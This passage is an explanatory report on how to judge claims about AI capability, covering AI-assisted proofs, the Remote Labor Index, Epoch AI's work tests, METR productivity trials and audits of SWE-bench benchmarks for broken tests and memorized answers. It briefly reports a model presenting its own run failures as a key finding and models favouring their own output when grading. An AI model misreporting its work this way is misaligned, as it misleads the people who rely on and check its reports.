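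Some skeptics make the weaker complaint that models only recombine known methods. A commenter on the newsletter of Gary Marcus, a well-known critic of AI companies, describes the unit distance proof as "probabilistic" retrieval. But most new mathematics combines known methods, and nobody had made this combination work before. The proof is evidence that AI can solve research problems, however the model found it.

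### What people, software and computing power contributed

A certificate doesn't show how it was found. For example, someone could find that the factors of 8,051 are 83 and 97 by trial division, by noticing that 8,051 = 90² − 7² = (90 − 7) × (90 + 7), or by remembering the answer from a book.

*What's the tech behind this new record-setting crypto crack?* (Hall, 2026) examines a viral post about the factoring of RSA-260, which mentioned "good old pencil and paper". The actual tools were an AI coding agent and many graphics chips (GPUs), but the factors would multiply to RSA-260 whichever tools had found them.

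The factoring of RSA-896 relied heavily on existing software and Anthropic's computers. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that the job took ten days and about 30 GPU-years, which works out to an average of nearly 1,100 GPUs running at a time. Claude adapted an established factoring program, CADO-NFS, to run on GPUs. *Claudeが2048台のGPUで因数分解したRSA-896の話* (technews, 2026) explains that Claude also managed the computation across as many as 2,048 GPUs while they were free from other jobs. The underlying algorithm did not get faster. The record is therefore good evidence that Claude can do demanding software engineering, but hardly any evidence that it can discover new mathematics.

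Ten people from Anthropic claimed the bounty for the elliptic-curve seeds. According to *Anthropic’s Claude AI Resolves Decades-Old Mystery Of NIST Elliptic Curve Seeds* (Faridi, 2026), one employee gave the problem to an internal research version of Claude without mentioning the joke theory, and the model solved it in under 30 minutes. Anyone can use the seeds to check the recipe, but not how long the model took or what the employee typed. The calculations are quick on modern computers, so most of the difficulty was in working out what to try. Leaving out the theory may have helped, because human searchers had spent their time looking for a sentence.

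Alpöge says he guided the work on the Riemann hypothesis. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), he had Claude start with an easier setting, then steered it toward another in which he hoped to combine two ideas. He says Claude itself came up with a key step near the end. The work took months of repeated expert direction, so it shows what an outstanding number theorist can do with Claude, not what Claude would do for a customer who typed in the problem.

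OpenAI, by contrast, described the unit distance proof as the model's own work. Some of Marcus's readers suspect that the company's mathematicians had tuned the model or its scaffold for this one problem. They offer no evidence, and OpenAI has not published enough to settle the matter. One of them quotes the mathematician Melanie Matchett Wood, who wrote in OpenAI's companion paper that she believed experts like those who studied the proof would have found a counterexample if they had spent a similar amount of time looking for one. If so, the problem had stayed open more because experts had not spent enough time on it than because they lacked the ability to solve it, and the model's capacity for sustained effort gave it an advantage that would not carry over to every hard problem.

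### What a rerun would add

Soon after OpenAI's announcement, the mathematician Xiao Ma got the same disproof from ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, which anyone could use. Hoel read the transcript and found that Ma had given the model only modest hints. Ma had told it that a disproof existed, asked for a few profound ideas and then asked it to expand on one. Noam Brown, who leads OpenAI's reasoning team, replied that the new model's advantage was that it made such discoveries easier.

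The hint was useful, since most mathematicians had expected the conjecture to be true. But a program could supply it for every open conjecture by running the model twice, telling it once that a proof exists and once that a disproof exists, for about twice the cost. Barreto and Price had already done something similar. GPT-5.2 made little progress when told that a problem was unsolved, so they led it to believe that the problem was easier than it was. The unit distance proof therefore shows that AI could produce research mathematics by May 2026, but not that OpenAI's unreleased model was far ahead of its public one. Hoel wants companies to test whether their older models can make a discovery before they credit it to a new model.

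Developers could make such results much more informative by publishing how they got them. The complete logs would show who suggested each important idea, and the prompts would show any hints like Ma's. The cost would help distinguish a quick solution from a vast search. Quanta Magazine reports that a second Google DeepMind team, which solved nine Erdős problems in May 2026, put the cost at a few hundred dollars per problem. For OpenAI's larger collections of results, from August and October 2026, readers would also need to know how many attempts failed.

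To show that a new model has an ability its predecessor lacked, the tester should give both models the same prompt, tools and computing budget, and run each many times. A single failure by the older model proves little, because a model that solves the problem 30% of the time will usually fail on one try. Even 20 failures in a row are compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%, since a model with that rate would fail all 20 tries about 5% of the time (0.86²⁰ ≈ 0.05).

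Outsiders can't run this experiment on an unreleased model. OpenAI used an internal model for the unit distance proof, and Anthropic used one for the seeds. Mathematicians can recheck the proofs, but they can't give the same model the same problem to see whether it succeeds again or how much help it needs.

Waiting for the model's release may not help either, because by then its training data may include the published proof, and a model with web access can look the proof up. Publishing a solution contaminates the problem for later tests, as leaked answers do with a benchmark. The best time for a rerun is therefore before publication, when a developer could let an outside evaluator try the new model and its predecessor on the problem with web search turned off.

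## The case for judging AI by real work and real events

The last of the five views is that readers should judge AI by whether its work satisfies the people who need it, or by whether its predictions come true. Many people need a floor plan, a working web page or an early storm warning, while few need a proof of the Riemann hypothesis. On this view, test scores and solved theorems matter less because they come from problems that can be stated exactly and graded easily, unlike most paid work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) add in *We tried to automate Epoch* that benchmark makers often set the difficulty by what earlier models could do instead of what people can do, and that developers sometimes train a model for the test, as schools coach students for the SAT.

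### The Remote Labor Index

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, and Scale AI built the *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025), a test made from freelance jobs that people had already completed. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and collected 550 samples of their past work, paying an average of $41 per project. They then discarded projects that needed conversation with a client or that judges could not open in a web browser, and added some from other sources. The final 240 include animations, product designs, architectural drawings and data analyses. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and the most expensive cost over $10,000.

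Each project consists of a brief, the files needed for the job and the professional's finished work. An AI agent gets the brief and the files. Three human judges separately compare its result with the professional's and assess whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work, and the majority decides. The researchers first tried detailed checklists, but found that a design could satisfy every item and still fall below professional standards. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the AI's work is at least as good as the professional's.

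In October 2025 the index's makers tested six agents. The best, Manus, succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were worth $1,720 out of a possible $143,991, or 1.2%, so they were cheaper than the average project. Judges rated 45.6% of all the agents' results as poor work and 35.7% as incomplete. In one typical failure, the client had asked for an eight-minute video and the agent delivered eight seconds.

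In November 2026, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reported a rate of 41.3% for the company's new model. The project counts below are calculated from the published percentages.

| Agent or model | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 | Published by |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1.7% | 4 | The index's makers, October 2025 |
| Manus | 2.5% | 6 | The index's makers, October 2025 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% | 43 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
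| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% | 50 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% | 51 | Anthropic, November 2026 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 | Anthropic, November 2026 |

Anthropic's page does not say who ran the agents or judged the results, and it refers readers to a longer technical document for methods. The early figures come from the test's makers, but the later ones come from Anthropic, which was selling the winning model. The makers keep 230 of the projects private, so Anthropic could hardly have obtained the scores without their help, which is some reassurance.

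The rise is too large to be luck. A score of 41.3% on 240 projects has a standard error of about 3.2 points, which gives a 95% interval from 35% to 48%. More generous judges or a better scaffold could explain part of the increase, but judges would have had to become far more lenient to turn six successes into 99. The ranking of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, however, depends on a single project.

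### Epoch AI's test on its own work

An employer can run a similar test with its own tasks. In an essay published by Epoch AI, Anson Ho, a researcher there, proposed picking tasks that people do regularly at work and checking from time to time how well AI does them. He tried this with tasks from his own job, and the AI agents failed every one.

The organization then widened the experiment. In the October 2026 round, described by Mantell and Stewart (2026) in *The Epoch Brief*, six models attempted 11 tasks in graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, data-center research and experiment design. Each model received its own workspace, a Google account and about as much background as a new employee would get, and had one attempt with no human help. The graders used a rubric listing the requirements that a human colleague's work would have to meet. A score of 100% meant that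 Epoch AI could safely hand the task over.

Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led with 65%. Hong and colleagues stress that all of those tasks still count as failures, because a manager would have rejected the work or sent it back. The missing 35% may also contain the hard part of the job. In a pilot experiment, for example, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length too low, so 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was studying. Fable 5.1 produced a chart too crowded to read easily, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch AI's house style.

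On November 17, Hong (2026) reported a second round with six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* None met the standard for employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. Two Claude models reached the level of an outside contractor at analyzing a data center. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempt and had trouble identifying the important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people, which suggests they may be unreliable graders.

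The same two models are roughly tied at the top of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, but Epoch AI's staff found a 17-point difference between them. This is probably because the index uses tasks whose answers a grader can check, while much of Epoch AI's work requires judgment about what is worth doing or showing. In October the models had done best on clearly defined work such as coding and data analysis.

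But the test is small. If the November round again had about 11 tasks, and the gap between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the standard error of the average gap would be 25/√11, or about 7.5 points. A 17-point gap would be a little over twice that, enough to suggest a real difference on this kind of work but not enough to estimate its size well.

Models rank differently on other kinds of work. GDPx, a set of 206 tasks from 14 specialized data suppliers, covers fields such as chip design, law and quantitative trading. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) ranks GPT-6.2 Astra first, though it calls the model bad at software engineering. Rankings can also depend on how graders score the same tasks. On AA-Briefcase, a test of office work in Anthropic's launch table, Fable 5.2 beats Opus 5.5 by 66.1% to 61.2%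 when graders score by rubric. Opus 5.5 leads by 1800 to 1785 on an Elo scale, which rates models by head-to-head comparisons.

So none of these tests can settle a claim as broad as "good at real work". OpenAI promises "professional outputs that match industry standards" in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, but Epoch AI found that the model did not meet Epoch's own standards. Both could be right if the industries differ, but an employer can learn more by testing the model on a dozen of its own tasks than from either statement.

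### Programmers who thought they were faster

A model that fails to complete a job alone might still make a worker much more productive. Finding out requires comparing people who work with AI to people who work without it.

METR ran the best-known trial of this kind between February and June 2025. It recruited 16 experienced programmers from major open-source projects, whose code anyone can read and improve. The programmers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly jobs of an hour or two, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI tools, so any consistent difference in working time should come from AI and not from programmers choosing easier tasks for it.

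The tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% interval 2% to 39%). The programmers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%.

That result applies to the tools of early 2025 and to people who knew their own code extremely well. METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025, with ten of the original programmers and 47 new ones, on more than 800 tasks. With AI, the returning programmers now finished 18% faster (interval from 38% faster to 9% slower) and the newcomers 4% faster (15% faster to 9% slower), but both intervals include zero.

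METR itself considers these figures unreliable and probably too low. Many programmers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, particularly after METR cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 20 hours by hand but only two with AI.

A trial could miss a large saving if programmers withhold the tasks where AI helps most. Suppose a programmer has eight tasks that each take four hours with or without AI, and two that each take 20 hours by hand but two hours with AI. All ten would take 72 hours without AI and 36 with it, a saving of half. If the programmer submits only the first eight, the trial will show no saving. Other programmers in the trial left tasks unfinished when they were randomly assigned to do them without AI, or worked on something else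 while an agent was running, which made their hours hard to count.

METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Respondents gave lower estimates of the increase in the value of their work, with medians between 1.4 and 2 times depending on the wording of the question.

It makes sense that gains in speed and gains in value differ. If a researcher uses AI to build in one hour a data display that would have taken ten hours by hand, the work went ten times as fast. But the researcher might never have built it by hand, because it was worth only two hours of their usual work, and in that case the gain in value is twofold. Epoch AI gives the same warning about its own estimates of the working time behind Codex, OpenAI's coding tool.

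Even the lower answers to METR's survey may be too high. Respondents estimated that AI was already making their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025, when METR was measuring a slowdown among the 16 programmers in its earlier trial. The two groups were doing different work, so both results could be true, but the trial gives a good reason to distrust respondents' memories. METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also looked closely at seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. It could inspect the public work of two of them, and concluded that both had exaggerated. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so.

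The later work therefore makes a speedup likely by early 2026 but doesn't show how large it was. Neither trial provides much evidence about the models of late 2026.

### Forecasts that events can grade

A forecasting test on future events can't be contaminated, because no developer can have trained a model on answers that don't exist yet. For the same reason, no organizer has to keep the answers secret. The outcome determines whether each forecast was right. These advantages depend on publishing the forecasts beforehand with a reliable date. A test on past events is as open to contamination as any other.

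Forecasts also allow a scoring rule that rewards honesty. For a yes-or-no event, the Brier score is

(p − o)²,

where p is the stated probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower is better. A forecaster who believes that a storm has a 70% chance of reaching land, and says so, expects a score of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. Announcing 100% to look confident raises the expected score to 0.3. No other answer does better on average than the forecaster's real belief.

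Hurricanes provide a public test of forecasting every year. The US National Hurricane Center publishes official forecasts of each storm's path and strength, and anyone can later measure the distance between the predicted position and the real one. In June 2025 Google DeepMind began publishing its own tropical storm forecasts online. Over the 2025 Atlantic season, its AI model predicted storms' paths more accurately, on average, than the official forecasts did.

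The official forecasters are hard to beat because they compare many computer models before issuing their own predictions. Through a partnership with Google DeepMind, they could also consult its model. Their predictions of storm paths would have been more accurate, on average, if they had followed that model more closely.

One season has few storms, though, and forecasts of the same storm tend to be right or wrong together, as do answers to questions about the same reading passage, so an AI model can do well partly by luck. Picking the most accurate of several models after the season also rewards luck, as does publishing only the best result from ten versions of a model, so evaluators should choose the model before the season begins.

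The hurricane model is also specialized. Its success is excellent evidence that AI can predict storms, but it doesn't help a buyer judge whether a chatbot can write a contract. Most work, unlike a forecast, can't be checked against a later event.

### What customers' choices reveal

Millions of people decide every day whether to use AI, and their choices could serve as evidence that is easier to gather. If customers keep paying for a product, they presumably find it useful. A company would find it harder to fake years of repeat sales than a benchmark score.

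Sales are an imperfect measure of capability because they also depend on price, speed and habit. Anthropic charges $8 per million input tokens (a token is a short piece of text) for Fable 5.2, down from $10 for Fable 5.1, and also cut the output price by a fifth. The same amount of use therefore brings in 20% less revenue, even though the new model is better. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, finds Fable 5.2 not appreciably better than the company's Opus 5.5 for most purposes and recommends it for unusually hard or long tasks. Kan and colleagues point out that many tasks already can't justify its price. Customers may therefore choose a model they know is weaker.

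Use of AI can also grow without making anyone more productive. METR's 16 programmers believed that AI was saving them time when it was slowing them down, so they would presumably have renewed their subscriptions. In the later survey, the median worker was willing to give up 29% of a month's salary to keep AI tools for that month. METR treats this as weak evidence, partly because it had an AI model estimate the salaries, and partly because most of the benefit of faster work goes to the employer. Counts of output can also mislead. METR cites a figure that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, writes about 4% of the code contributions on GitHub, the main site for sharing code. That count includes useless contributions.

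Expert users can describe the quality of a model's work, which sales figures don't measure. In *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Mollick (2026) reports using early access to the model to ask it, in a single request, to make the most impressive thing he could show his readers. He judged the resulting video about as good as a human expert's. He defines artificial general intelligence as AI that matches most human experts at most intellectual tasks done on a computer, and he calls the model "almost" that, though he found important gaps. His account is a useful example of what the model can do, but the model was free to choose what to make, so it could avoid whatever it does badly.

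Customers' choices are most informative when they can check the work and will suffer if it is bad. Epoch AI removed a basic charting task from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. One such decision by people who publish charts for a living is better evidence of charting ability than a large number of subscriptions.

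### Costs, biased judges and leaks

Having people grade real work takes time. Judges for the Remote Labor Index averaged 11.4 minutes per result, so three judgments on each of 240 projects take about 137 hours per agent. A program can grade 500 coding tasks in about an hour. Randomized trials cost even more than human grading, and METR expects their cost to rise because the work people must do without AI takes longer and longer by comparison. By the time the results are ready, developers may have replaced the model. Benchmarks will therefore remain the practical way to compare dozens of models or test every small change. But a company about to give AI a whole category of work can still have someone review a few dozen results first.

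Human judges may be biased for or against AI. In the Remote Labor Index, judges compare the AI's work with a professional's and know which is which. Mazeika and colleagues rechecked the AI work that these judges had passed, to catch undeserved successes, but describe no similar check of the work they had failed. Epoch AI's graders were assessing possible replacements for themselves and their colleagues.

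Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time. But nearly everything the agents produced in 2025 was a failure, so high agreement is weak evidence that the judges were reliable. Two judges who each passed a random 3% of results would agree 94.2% of the time (0.97² + 0.03²). The judges' reliability matters far more when an agent succeeds on about two projects in five than it did when the success rate was 2.5%. Mazeika and colleagues expected agreement to fall as AI work became more complex, and proposed using more experienced judges and giving them more time. Hiding which result came from a person would also help, where the style doesn't reveal it.

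Real projects can leak like any other test. The index's makers published only ten of their projects and block certain websites because parts of some finished projects are online. The freelancers and their clients may still have copies, and testing a commercial model sends the private briefs to its developer's servers, as with most hidden tests. Leaks are easier to avoid when testing AI on current work, because new tasks arrive every week. A design studio can give a model the brief that came in this morning, before anyone has produced a solution that could leak.

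## How much of a coding score was memory and faulty grading

Scores on AI benchmarks have risen quickly, and the five views disagree about how much of the rise came from improved ability. Coding is the best-documented case. In 2026 OpenAI audited two widely quoted coding benchmarks and withdrew its support for both. Other researchers have since regraded old answers to one and repaired the other, so readers can estimate how much faulty grading changed the scores. The effect of memorized answers is harder to measure.

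### How a past fix becomes a test

SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from the history of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. Each task is based on a bug that a user reported and a programmer later fixed by submitting a code change along with new automatic tests. An agent receives the original report and the code as it was before the fix, then writes its own change, called a patch, without seeing the tests.

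A program grades the patch by running two sets of tests. One set failed before the original fix and passed after it, so it checks whether the patch solves the problem. The other set passed both before and after the fix, so it checks whether the patch broke anything else. The agent gets credit only if its patch passes both sets.

The weakness is that the programmer wrote the new tests to confirm one particular fix, not to judge every possible one. OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) gives an example from scikit-learn, a machine-learning library. A user had reported that a setting called "copy" did nothing. The hidden test required a warning that the setting was out of date, in the exact words the project's programmers had chosen in a later discussion. An agent that saw only the report had almost no chance of producing that wording.

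To remove such tasks, OpenAI worked with SWE-bench's makers and had 93 developers screen 1,699 of the benchmark's tasks. Three developers rated each task, and a serious objection from any one of them excluded it. This removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified in August 2024. OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 33.2% of the new set with the best scaffold, compared with 16% of the original set. The new set had fewer long tasks, but scores also rose among tasks of similar estimated difficulty, which suggests the screening removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

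### The audit of February 2026

Eighteen months later the best score was 80.9%, up only six points in half a year. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examined whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the benchmark. The company ran its o3 model 64 times and selected the 138 tasks the model did not solve consistently. At least six experienced engineers independently reviewed each of these tasks, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%).

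In 49 of these tasks, the tests were too narrow, meaning they accepted only one way of writing the fix. One task came from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. The report was a request for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers had declared for their data. The hidden tests tried to load a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the report. A patch that produced perfect diagrams but named the function differently would fail before the tests checked any diagram.

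Another 26 tasks had tests that were too wide, checking for things the agent hadn't been asked to do. In a task from the algebra program sympy, the original programmer had fixed three separate problems. The agent received the report of only one, about a missing solution to a type of equation, but the tests covered all three. OpenAI found that models often fixed the problem described but failed the tests for the other two. The last seven tasks had miscellaneous faults.

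OpenAI found flaws in 59.4% of the tasks it audited, but it audited only tasks that o3 found difficult, where faulty tests are most likely. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* wrongly applied that figure to the whole benchmark. The 82 flawed tasks make up 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks. If nobody could pass them fairly, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model at 80.9% would have almost no room to improve.

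Faulty tests also matter more as models get better. In 2024 GPT-4o failed about 334 of the 500 tasks, so the 82 flawed ones could account for at most a quarter of its failures. If a model fails only 100 tasks, the flawed ones could account for 82 of those failures. The same tasks could therefore measure progress reasonably well in the benchmark's first year and later become almost useless for comparing the best models.

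The 84% ceiling is only approximate. OpenAI described the flawed tasks as extremely difficult or impossible, so a model could still pass some of them, for example by happening to choose the name "get_annotation". R&D World (2026), in a June table compiled from the developers' own documents, lists two scores above the ceiling, 88.6% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 95.5% for Claude Mythos 5. Mythos 5 therefore solved about 478 tasks. Since only 418 tasks lie outside the flawed group, it must have passed at least 60 of the 82 flawed ones. It may have worked out or guessed what the tests required, or it may have had the answers from its training data. The engineers may also have been too pessimistic about some of the tasks.

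### What the models remembered

The fixes behind SWE-bench are public, and developers train models on public code. OpenAI warned in 2024 that models trained on internet text had probably seen the tasks. For the 2026 audit, it looked for direct evidence of this in a chat version of its own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

OpenAI used another model, GPT-5, to question the model being tested. For each task, GPT-5 received the description, the original fix and the tests, and had 15 turns to draw out details. A judge model rated how much task-specific information the tested model produced. When the result looked like strong evidence of memory, another judge checked that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer in its questions.

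All three models reproduced details of some tasks. GPT-5.2 was given a fragment of one description and produced the exact condition a programmer had added to the login code of Django, a framework for building websites. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from the changed code exactly. Gemini 3 Flash gave the details of a task and its fix when GPT-5 had supplied only the task's ID number. OpenAI published examples but did not report what share of the 500 tasks each model could reproduce, so the experiment shows contamination but not how much it raised the scores.

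Remembering a fix doesn't always help, either. The one that Gemini recalled changes the end of a short text pattern so that usernames can't finish with a line break. The user's report nearly states this, and a competent model could write the fix without having seen it. Memory helps most when the tests require something the report doesn't mention. One task's tests required a new Django setting called "edit_only". GPT-5.2 wrote in its reasoning that Django had introduced a setting of that name in about version 4.1, and then added it. Knowing a popular framework's history is part of a programmer's expertise, but it wouldn't help with a company's private code.

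GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had identified as almost impossible. These are worth 6.2 points on a 500-task benchmark, slightly more than the 6.0 points the best score had gained in the previous six months. A six-point gain at that level therefore couldn't be used as evidence of better programming. This doesn't prove that the whole gain came from memory, because earlier models may have solved some of the same tasks.

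### The audit of SWE-Bench Pro

In February OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark from Scale AI with longer tasks. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and people added written requirements to each task's original report. OpenAI had also checked whether models had memorized the answers. It found some cases, but fewer than with SWE-bench Verified, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory.

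The best score on the public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported an audit of all 731 tasks. An automatic filter checked the instructions, tests and models' attempts, and flagged 286 as possibly broken. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times with access to the project's code, and a researcher made the final decision. This process classified 200 tasks as broken, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and retracted its recommendation after five months.

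Scores fall when tests are too strict, or when instructions omit a requirement or point the agent toward the wrong behavior. Tests that are too weak raise scores. The SWE-bench Verified audit was unlikely to find weak tests because it examined tasks that o3 often failed, and tasks that are too easy to pass would rarely be among them. In SWE-Bench Pro, the engineers named weak tests as the most common fault in 9.4% of all tasks, while the agent-led review put the figure at 4.1%.

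A model that scored 80.3% passed about 587 tasks. The table works out how many of them must have been broken.

| | Agent-led review | Engineers' review |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks judged broken | 200 | 249 |
| Tasks not judged broken | 531 (72.6%) | 482 (65.9%) |
| Fewest broken tasks the model can have passed | 56 | 105 |
| Broken tasks whose main fault was weak tests | 30 | 69 |
| Fewest passes on tasks broken in other ways | 26 | 36 |

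Even if the model passed every task with weak tests, it must also have passed at least 26 to 36 tasks that should have been unfairly hard. As with SWE-bench Verified, it could have passed those tasks through inference, lucky guesses or memory.

### Regrading the failures

*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) measured how many correct patches the strict tests in SWE-bench Verified had rejected. Two AI models read each task's description and tests, and flagged 117 of the 500 tasks because a reasonable fix could fail them. The top 30 submissions on the benchmark's public leaderboard solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others.

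That gap might only mean the flagged tasks were harder, so Aggarwal and Hu had an AI model loosen the tests and then regraded old patches. The loosened tests still had to reject the unrepaired code and accept the original fix. Of 2,186 patches that had failed only the tests for the new behavior, 61% now passed. If all of these were correct, each of the 30 submissions would gain 33 to 60 tasks, or 6.6 to 12 percentage points.

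Some of the patches that passed the loosened tests were surely wrong, since loosening any test lets bad work through. When Aggarwal and Hu forced the model to loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the failed patches passed, so they treat the gains as upper bounds.

The SWE-ABS project addressed the opposite error, tests that accept incorrect patches, by writing stronger tests. These rejected about 20% of the patches that had earned credit in 30 leading submissions. Suppose a submission passed 375 of the 500 tasks, or 75%. Loosening the strict tests would add about 45 tasks, the median gain, and raise its score to 84%. Strengthening the weak tests would remove about 75 and lower it to 60%. With both corrections it would score 69%. Each correction may be too large, but the example shows that a benchmark can misgrade a fifth or more of its tasks and still report a score that is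 off by only a few points, because the errors partly cancel.

The loosened tests would also change the rank of 28 of the 30 submissions, by up to ten places, and the stronger tests changed the rank of all 30. Defenders of benchmarks are right that rankings can survive bad grading when models are far apart, but small errors distort a list of leading systems most.

### Did ability rise?

Much of the progress may not have been real. OpenAI came close to this view in February, when it wrote that gains on SWE-bench Verified increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. Another interpretation is that models became much better at programming and the benchmarks could no longer measure the improvement.

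Broken tasks cannot account for the whole rise in the best SWE-Bench Pro score, which was 57 points, or about 417 tasks. Even if models had gone from failing all 249 broken tasks to passing them all, the other 168, worth 23 points, must have been tasks that the engineers had not judged broken. Better memory and better scaffolds could each explain some of that gain.

The repair of SWE-Bench Pro provides stronger evidence. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89. They classified 403 of these 480 tasks as having the kind of fault that makes correct work fail, and 56 as having weak tests or instructions that gave away part of the answer. Many of the repairs only narrowed which tests a script ran, so they may not have changed any grades. That is partly why the total is so much higher than OpenAI's.

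When an instruction left out something the tests required, the researchers added it to the instruction and didn't change the hidden tests. One task asked agents to list the applications on a Mac. If an application's name was unreadable, the tests expected "Sample" for a file called "Sample.app", but the instruction didn't say to drop the ending. No model had passed this task, but all five systems the researchers tried passed once the instruction mentioned the ending.

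In a set of 27 tasks with repaired instructions, every attempt before the repairs had failed on 18. After the repairs, all the leading systems solved 15 of those 18. Memory is a poor explanation for these successes, because a model that could recite the original fix would have passed the hidden tests before the repairs too. The sample is small, but on these 15 tasks the models could do the work and the benchmark had understated their ability.

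Claude Opus 5 passed all but four of the 642 remaining tasks, or 99.4%. The researchers had cut the agents' internet access so the models could not look up the published fixes. Dan and colleagues acknowledge that the models could still have memorized the fixes, because the projects and fixes are older than the models. The 19-point gap between 80.3% and 99.4% does not measure progress either, because both the model and the test had changed.

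Memory is also a poor explanation for the rise on SWE-bench Verified from 33.2% for GPT-4o to 95.5% for Mythos 5. The fixes were public before GPT-4o appeared, so its training data probably included many of them too. Newer models may memorize more of their training data, but memory would have had to improve enormously to account for most of a 62-point gain. The leading models' small losses in the retests on fresh questions described earlier also count against that explanation. Ability therefore rose a great deal over the two years, but the last few points gained before OpenAI's audit showed almost nothing about it.

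OpenAI stood to gain from telling customers to disregard SWE-Bench Pro scores, because by July it was far behind on the benchmark. R&D World's table lists GPT-5.5 at 58.6% and Mythos 5, from OpenAI's competitor Anthropic, at 80.3%. The Decoder had noted in February that a contaminated benchmark can make a company's rivals look better than they are. OpenAI published the audit the same month it made GPT-5.6 generally available, on July 9 according to TMTPost's *GPT-5.6来了，Fable 5慌了？*.

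But the audits also embarrassed OpenAI. It had helped create SWE-bench Verified, it used its own GPT-5.2 as an example of contamination, and it had to withdraw advice it had given five months earlier. More importantly, Scale AI's researchers, who had reason to defend their company's benchmark, found even more tasks that needed repair. The repairs didn't put OpenAI in the lead either, since its best system on the new version, GPT-6 Astra, scored 96.9%, behind two of Anthropic's. OpenAI's motive is a reason to check the audits, and the checks have largely supported them.

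### Audit trails and automatic checks

Ganhotra (2026), in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, points out that OpenAI published its findings without its verdict on each task. Outsiders could have checked the findings more easily with those verdicts. He proposes a rule for the whole field, "no leaderboard without an audit trail". Every published score would come with an account of how people reviewed the benchmark, what they removed, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, and what the organizers did to prevent leaks. The developer would also report a separate score on any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. Ganhotra wants the same disclosures for companies' internal benchmarks.

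Scoring the flawed tasks separately can reveal a difference between models that the overall score hides. Suppose two models each pass 400 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, for a score of 80%. The first passes 31 of the 82 flawed tasks and the second passes 60, perhaps because it has memorized more of the original fixes. On the remaining 418 tasks, the first scores 88% and the second 81%. The first would probably work better for a buyer whose private code neither model has seen.

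Developers already disclose a little of this. Ganhotra found a note in OpenAI's launch material for GPT-5.5 that "labs have noted evidence of memorization" on SWE-Bench Pro. Anthropic said in its announcement of Claude Opus 4.7 that its own checks had flagged some problems in three versions of SWE-bench. Readers can see from such footnotes that a score may be too high, but not by how much.

A thorough audit takes a manageable amount of skilled labor. Repairing SWE-Bench Pro took 23 engineers a total of 404 hours, or about two hours for each of the 200 tasks that the last round of automatic checks had flagged. Better automatic checks could reduce the work. Sanmi Koyejo and Sang Truong of Stanford University look for questions that unusually many models get wrong, then have a language model explain what might be wrong with each question before a person decides. Stanford HAI's *Squashing 'Fantastic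 Bugs'* (2025) reports that 84% of the questions their method flagged across nine benchmarks had real faults. In one case, the official answer was "$5", and the grader had rejected "5 dollars" and "$5.00". Correcting one benchmark raised the model DeepSeek-R1 from third-lowest to second place.

That 84% is the share of flags that were correct, and it doesn't measure how many faults the method missed. Aggarwal and Hu also measured misses, and their two AI judges caught 89% of the tasks that people had already identified as too strict and wrongly flagged 4% of those known to be fair. They tested the judges only on clear cases, and the judges will probably do worse on borderline ones. The judges don't see how any model performed, so they can't judge a task faulty merely because models fail it.

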